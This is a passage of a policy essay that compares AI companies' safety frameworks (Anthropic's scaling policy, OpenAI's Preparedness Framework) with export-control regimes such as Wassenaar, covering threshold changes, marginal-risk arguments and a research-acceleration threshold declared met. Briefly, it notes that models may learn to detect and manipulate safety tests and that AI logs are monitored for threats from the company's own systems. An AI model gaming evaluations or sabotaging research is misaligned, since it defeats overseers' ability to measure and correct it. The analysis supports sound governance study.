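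OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published similar frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this threshold can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Who may change a threshold

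The table compares Anthropic's procedure with Wassenaar's.

| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who proposes a change** | Any of the 42 states | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **Who approves it** | All 42 states | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body |
| **How often** | Once a year | No fixed interval |
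| **Notice before it applies** | Usually months, while states transpose the change | None required; the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect |
| **If others already supply the item** | States can cite this as a reason to remove the entry | The company can cite this as a reason to go ahead despite high risk |

A company can revise a threshold far faster than a multilateral regime can. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, an average of 34 days apart. Two of them, issued 97 days apart, changed the wording of the automated-research threshold, and another changed the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

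No rule makes Anthropic reconsider its thresholds at set times. In March 2025 it had promised to reassess the whole list whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards, but its current policy doesn't include that promise. The policy does require a risk report every three to six months, which must discuss whether the company's models have crossed any threshold. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists sections on changes to two thresholds since the previous report. The reports therefore give the company a regular chance to notice that a threshold is out of date, but don't oblige it to change the threshold.

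Anthropic has also loosened a threshold in a way that resembles decontrol. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company changed this threshold to a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. It had concluded that the level of ability originally specified did not justify those safeguards. In Wassenaar's terms, Anthropic argued that the item lacked significance, not that it was available elsewhere.

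Requiring consensus tends to keep useless entries on control lists, but Anthropic's executives need only their own board's approval to loosen a threshold, and the company can profit from doing so. A company can drop a useful safeguard this way in a month. Anthropic publishes its changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can object to a change but can't stop it.

### When rivals already offer the capability

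Anthropic and OpenAI both allow for the possibility that a rival will release a dangerous model with weaker protections. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may then adjust its requirements if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These terms may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

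Anthropic's clause lets the company argue, when deciding to go ahead with a model, that its models add little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The company calls this marginal risk analysis. If it relies partly on that argument when the industry-wide risk is high, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report, not just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

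This clause leaves the threshold unchanged. Similarly, the United States kept large drones in the missile regime's strictest category, but its licensing officers stopped presuming that they should refuse export licenses for them.

These clauses rest on the same reasoning as foreign availability, but under the American procedure an exporter has to convince the Commerce Department, while an AI company decides for itself. The President can keep a control in place during negotiations. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's policy is the duty to report its efforts to encourage regulation, which has no deadline and does not delay the model.

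Under the American procedure, a control stays until officials find that the item is available abroad. Anthropic's policy instead requires evidence about competitors before two of its promises apply. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. That promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a similarly strong argument. Neither promise applies if the evidence about competitors is unclear, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. OpenAI's clause is closer to the American procedure, since the company keeps its safeguards until it has confirmed a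 change.

### Comparable quality and sufficient quantity

Neither company defines how similar a rival's model must be. The American procedure tests whether the foreign item is of comparable quality and whether it is available in sufficient quantity. Both tests need adapting before they can apply to a model. The following is inference from how those tests work.

Two models with the same score on a biology test are not necessarily comparable, because one may need an expert to write the prompts or cost a hundred times as much to run. A closed model that scores 80 per cent but refuses dangerous requests may also be less useful to an attacker than an open-weight model that scores 60 per cent but whose refusals the attacker can remove. A fair comparison would measure how much each model helps the kind of person named in the threshold, given the safeguards that person would actually face.

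The comparison also has to cover the specific capability that the protections guard against. If an open-weight model can help a graduate make a known toxin, a developer has some reason to relax its protections against that use, but not those against novel weapons, which the open model may not be able to help with. Similarly, a broad control-list entry for etching machines could lead governments to decontrol advanced machines because simpler ones are widely available.

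Quantity means something different for software. Sastry and colleagues point out that trained models are easy to share and that one person's use does not reduce another's. A single published copy can therefore supply everyone who has the chips to run it. A rival's closed model may also serve millions of people, but its owner can block an account, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. The supply is sufficient only while the owner keeps offering the model to the users who cause concern. An open-weight release is much better evidence of lasting availability than a competitor's online service.

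Open-weight models are also easier to check. Any laboratory can download one and test it with the refusals removed, and another can repeat the test. A developer can question a rival's closed model through the public service, but refusals may hide what the model can do, and the rival may change it the following week. American officials assessing Chinese etching machines visited a factory that made them, but an AI company has no right to inspect a competitor.

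An independent evaluator could compare rival developers' models, but even evaluators with good access have trouble reporting what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, drew on extensive private data from the company. Anthropic could remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could speed up other developers. Two rivals having their models compared would have the same reason to keep the evidence secret, so readers might be told that the models are comparable in quality without being able to check.

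### Added risk and total risk

Anthropic gives a practical reason for considering only the risk its models add. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company wrote in its policy that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. A filter that blocks bioweapons requests may also block a virologist's legitimate question. If an attacker can use an equivalent open model instead, the filter burdens the virologist without hindering the attacker much.

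This is a retreat from Anthropic's original position. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. That commitment did not depend on what rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks whether the company broke promises, or benefited from people who had acted on them. Both points can be right, since a company may reserve the right to change a promise and still gain from the trust it creates.

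A more basic objection is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose a group has a 2 per cent chance of making a weapon without AI help, and each developer may release a model that raises that chance by one percentage point over the best model already available. Because each release raises the baseline for the next, the chance reaches 12 per cent after ten such releases, although no developer exceeded the limit.

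Developers can also justify releasing a model by pointing to each other. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and releasing either model alone would create a risk R. If both companies release theirs, the risk is still R, because an attacker needs only one.

- Company A's added risk, given B's release, is R − R = 0.
- Company B's added risk, given A's release, is also R − R = 0.

Each company can truthfully report that it adds nothing, even though together they have created all of R. If each waits for the other, neither can use this argument, but each may expect the other to release first and prepare accordingly. The calculation only shows what would happen if one company stopped alone, not if both did.

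The second model may also add more than this calculation suggests. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting past any one company's safeguards, independent of the result with any other. The chance of getting past at least one is then 23 per cent with five companies and 40 per cent with ten. In practice these figures would be lower, because the same trick often works on several models, but each new provider still gives the attacker another chance.

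The added-risk argument is sound largely to the extent that rivals would act the same way whatever Anthropic did. An open-weight model already on thousands of computers will stay there regardless, so it is fair to treat its risk as unavoidable. But a competitor may change its planned release in response to Anthropic's. Anthropic hopes to influence the industry partly by setting an example, and the more realistic that hope is, the less it can treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed.

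Anthropic's policy limits the problem in two ways. First, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. Second, the threshold for novel weapons uses a fixed baseline. It compares what a well-resourced team could do using the model with what the team could have done in a world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. Competitors' later releases cannot raise that baseline, so a series of small advances eventually crosses the threshold. Those releases can still affect the decision about whether to go ahead, through the marginal-risk clause.

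Judging a model only by the risk it adds seems reasonable when it is compared with open-weight models that anyone can already use, and only on the same capability. This is a much weaker justification for matching another company's closed model, because both companies could still withdraw their models.

### A threshold met on expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on what it expected to happen. A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI capabilities accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research.

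To meet the acceleration test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would have expected without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it had seen over an extended period without them. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. To double that rate, the company would need about an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year.

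Evidence from before November put the acceleration close to that threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic's August report put it at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated from the private version that the company's figures implied 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean roughly a 76-fold improvement, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

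The wording had also changed a week earlier, in the version of 8 July, which specified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if it would have been far slower without AI. For example, if other sources of progress weakened so that yearly improvement without AI would have fallen from ninefold to threefold, but automated research kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, which had proved hard to define. The reason is sensible, but outsiders would find it easier to trust the result if someone other than the company being measured had fixed the definition beforehand.

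On 10 November Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Zinner quotes the filing's statement that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. In the documentation for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

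Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements arrive late. A benchmark result reflects research Anthropic finished months before, and the company acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had failed to notice an acceleration until after it happened. If Anthropic waited for proof, it might still be preparing its safeguards when it needed them.

The Wassenaar experts faced the same problem in 2005, when they based a computer limit on chips not yet in production. They changed the number to suit the date when it would matter, whereas Anthropic kept its threshold and declared in advance that it had been met. Overestimating future chips would have led the experts to exempt computers they meant to control, but if Anthropic has overestimated its future models, it will take precautions too early, which costs money but does not make anyone less safe.

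The Wassenaar forecast was easier to check because anyone could later compare it with the chips manufacturers produced. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted material. A published forecast with a review date would let readers check whether the expected acceleration had happened, much as a validity note makes Wassenaar members review an entry.

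OpenAI's standard for Astra fell between expecting a capability and observing it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced, before testing was complete, that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had critical capabilities. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Further tests could settle OpenAI's uncertainty within weeks because the model already existed, whereas nobody can test Anthropic's expectation until the company has built the models.

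Anthropic's own plans once the threshold is met include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI-development activity, using AI to search the logs for threats (including from its own AI systems), and publishing risk reports with outside review. The policy also recommends that developers at this level protect their models against attackers as capable as top-tier states, but this is one of its industry recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally. In the filing, Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications".

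### Three assumptions behind export controls

According to Evans, export controls depend on the assumptions that governments can define the item, identify its recipients and control its transfer. The table applies these assumptions to models that developers make available in different ways. This is an inference and does not come from Evans.

| Assumption | Closed model used online | Open-weight model | Model used only inside its developer |
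|---|---|---|---|
| **The item can be defined** | Partly | Partly, and users can retrain it | Partly |
| **The recipients can be identified** | Often, through their accounts | No | Yes, they are the company's staff |
| **The transfer can be controlled** | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | Only before release | No transfer takes place |

The item is hard to define in every case. A government can identify a file of model weights exactly, but the same file may pass or fail a test depending on the tools, instructions and time the tester gives it. In 2024 Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The company now has to make a case that a model is safe, and reviewers can disagree about that case in a way they could not about a drone's flight time. Anthropic also warns that models may become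 better at detecting and manipulating tests, a problem that does not arise when timing a drone's flight.

A closed model fits the other two assumptions fairly well. Its developer has more control than an exporter of machine tools in one respect, because it can cut off a customer after the sale. The developer can also give trusted laboratories access that it refuses to others, which resembles licensing. But it is easier to create a false identity for an online account than for a factory, and a company with millions of users cannot investigate them all.

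Neither assumption holds once a model's weights are released openly. The developer does not know who has downloaded the model, and deleting it from a website does not remove the copies. Restoring a control on a machine still restricts new sales of it, but restoring a safeguard after the weights are public affects only later models. Relaxing a threshold enough to let a developer publish weights is therefore nearly permanent, and calls for better evidence than loosening the filters on an online service.

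The comparison with control lists barely fits models that a company uses internally. The thresholds for automated research and sabotage concern what happens when a company relies on its own systems, and the danger can arise before any customer has access. An export licence would not help, because nothing leaves the company. Foreign availability is also a poor guide, because the fact that a rival's model can carry out research safely does not make another company's model less likely to sabotage its work.

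### Proposals that draw on control lists

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the Wassenaar Arrangement with four other arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to find ways to govern advanced AI. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification, and governing bodies with enough technical expertise to track breakthroughs and adapt quickly. Wassenaar's delegations have that expertise, but it has no inspectors, and its consensus rule let Russia block updates.

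Another of their cases, the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests a different decision rule. The agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a board of 35 states. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and all the member states elect the other 22. The board chooses the agency's head by a two-thirds majority, so no single state can block a choice. A similar board could set AI thresholds while guaranteeing seats to the leading AI states. This extends the comparison, and those states might refuse to join a body that could outvote them on their most valuable technology.

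In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose an international system that could stop very large training runs, and cite Wassenaar as one model for it. An expert panel would meet regularly to update the system's global compute limit, and regulators could put the changes into effect quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

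The panel would use capability tests to decide how far to move the limit. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations, and the best models trained with that amount score 70 per cent on a broad set of tests. If a developer later reaches 70 per cent with 4×10²⁴ operations, the panel could lower the limit to 4×10²⁴. Developers could still calculate before training whether a model would exceed the limit, but the limit would be tied to what models can do.

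Al Ramiah and colleagues do not want to use capability tests as the main trigger, because tests cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought to look for. They think broad tests of ability could be enough for adjusting a compute limit, with a large safety margin for errors. The method would still lag, because the panel would not learn that 4×10²⁴ operations suffice until someone had trained such a model. It would also depend on developers reporting their training compute honestly. The panel could reduce the lag by forecasting the next improvement, as the Wassenaar experts did, but its decisions would then be easier to dispute.

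Anthropic's 2026 recommendation comes closer to a regime for capabilities. Anthropic suggests that third parties should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. If governments do this through national laws, they should try to agree on common standards, including standards of evidence. Until then, independent auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

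Such a reviewer could address the problem of companies citing one another. It could examine both models in confidence, apply one test of comparable quality, and assess their combined risk. It could also ask both companies to keep their safeguards, which neither can require of the other. But it would need access to each company's unreleased results, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that companies will resist publishing the evidence even when they agree to share it.
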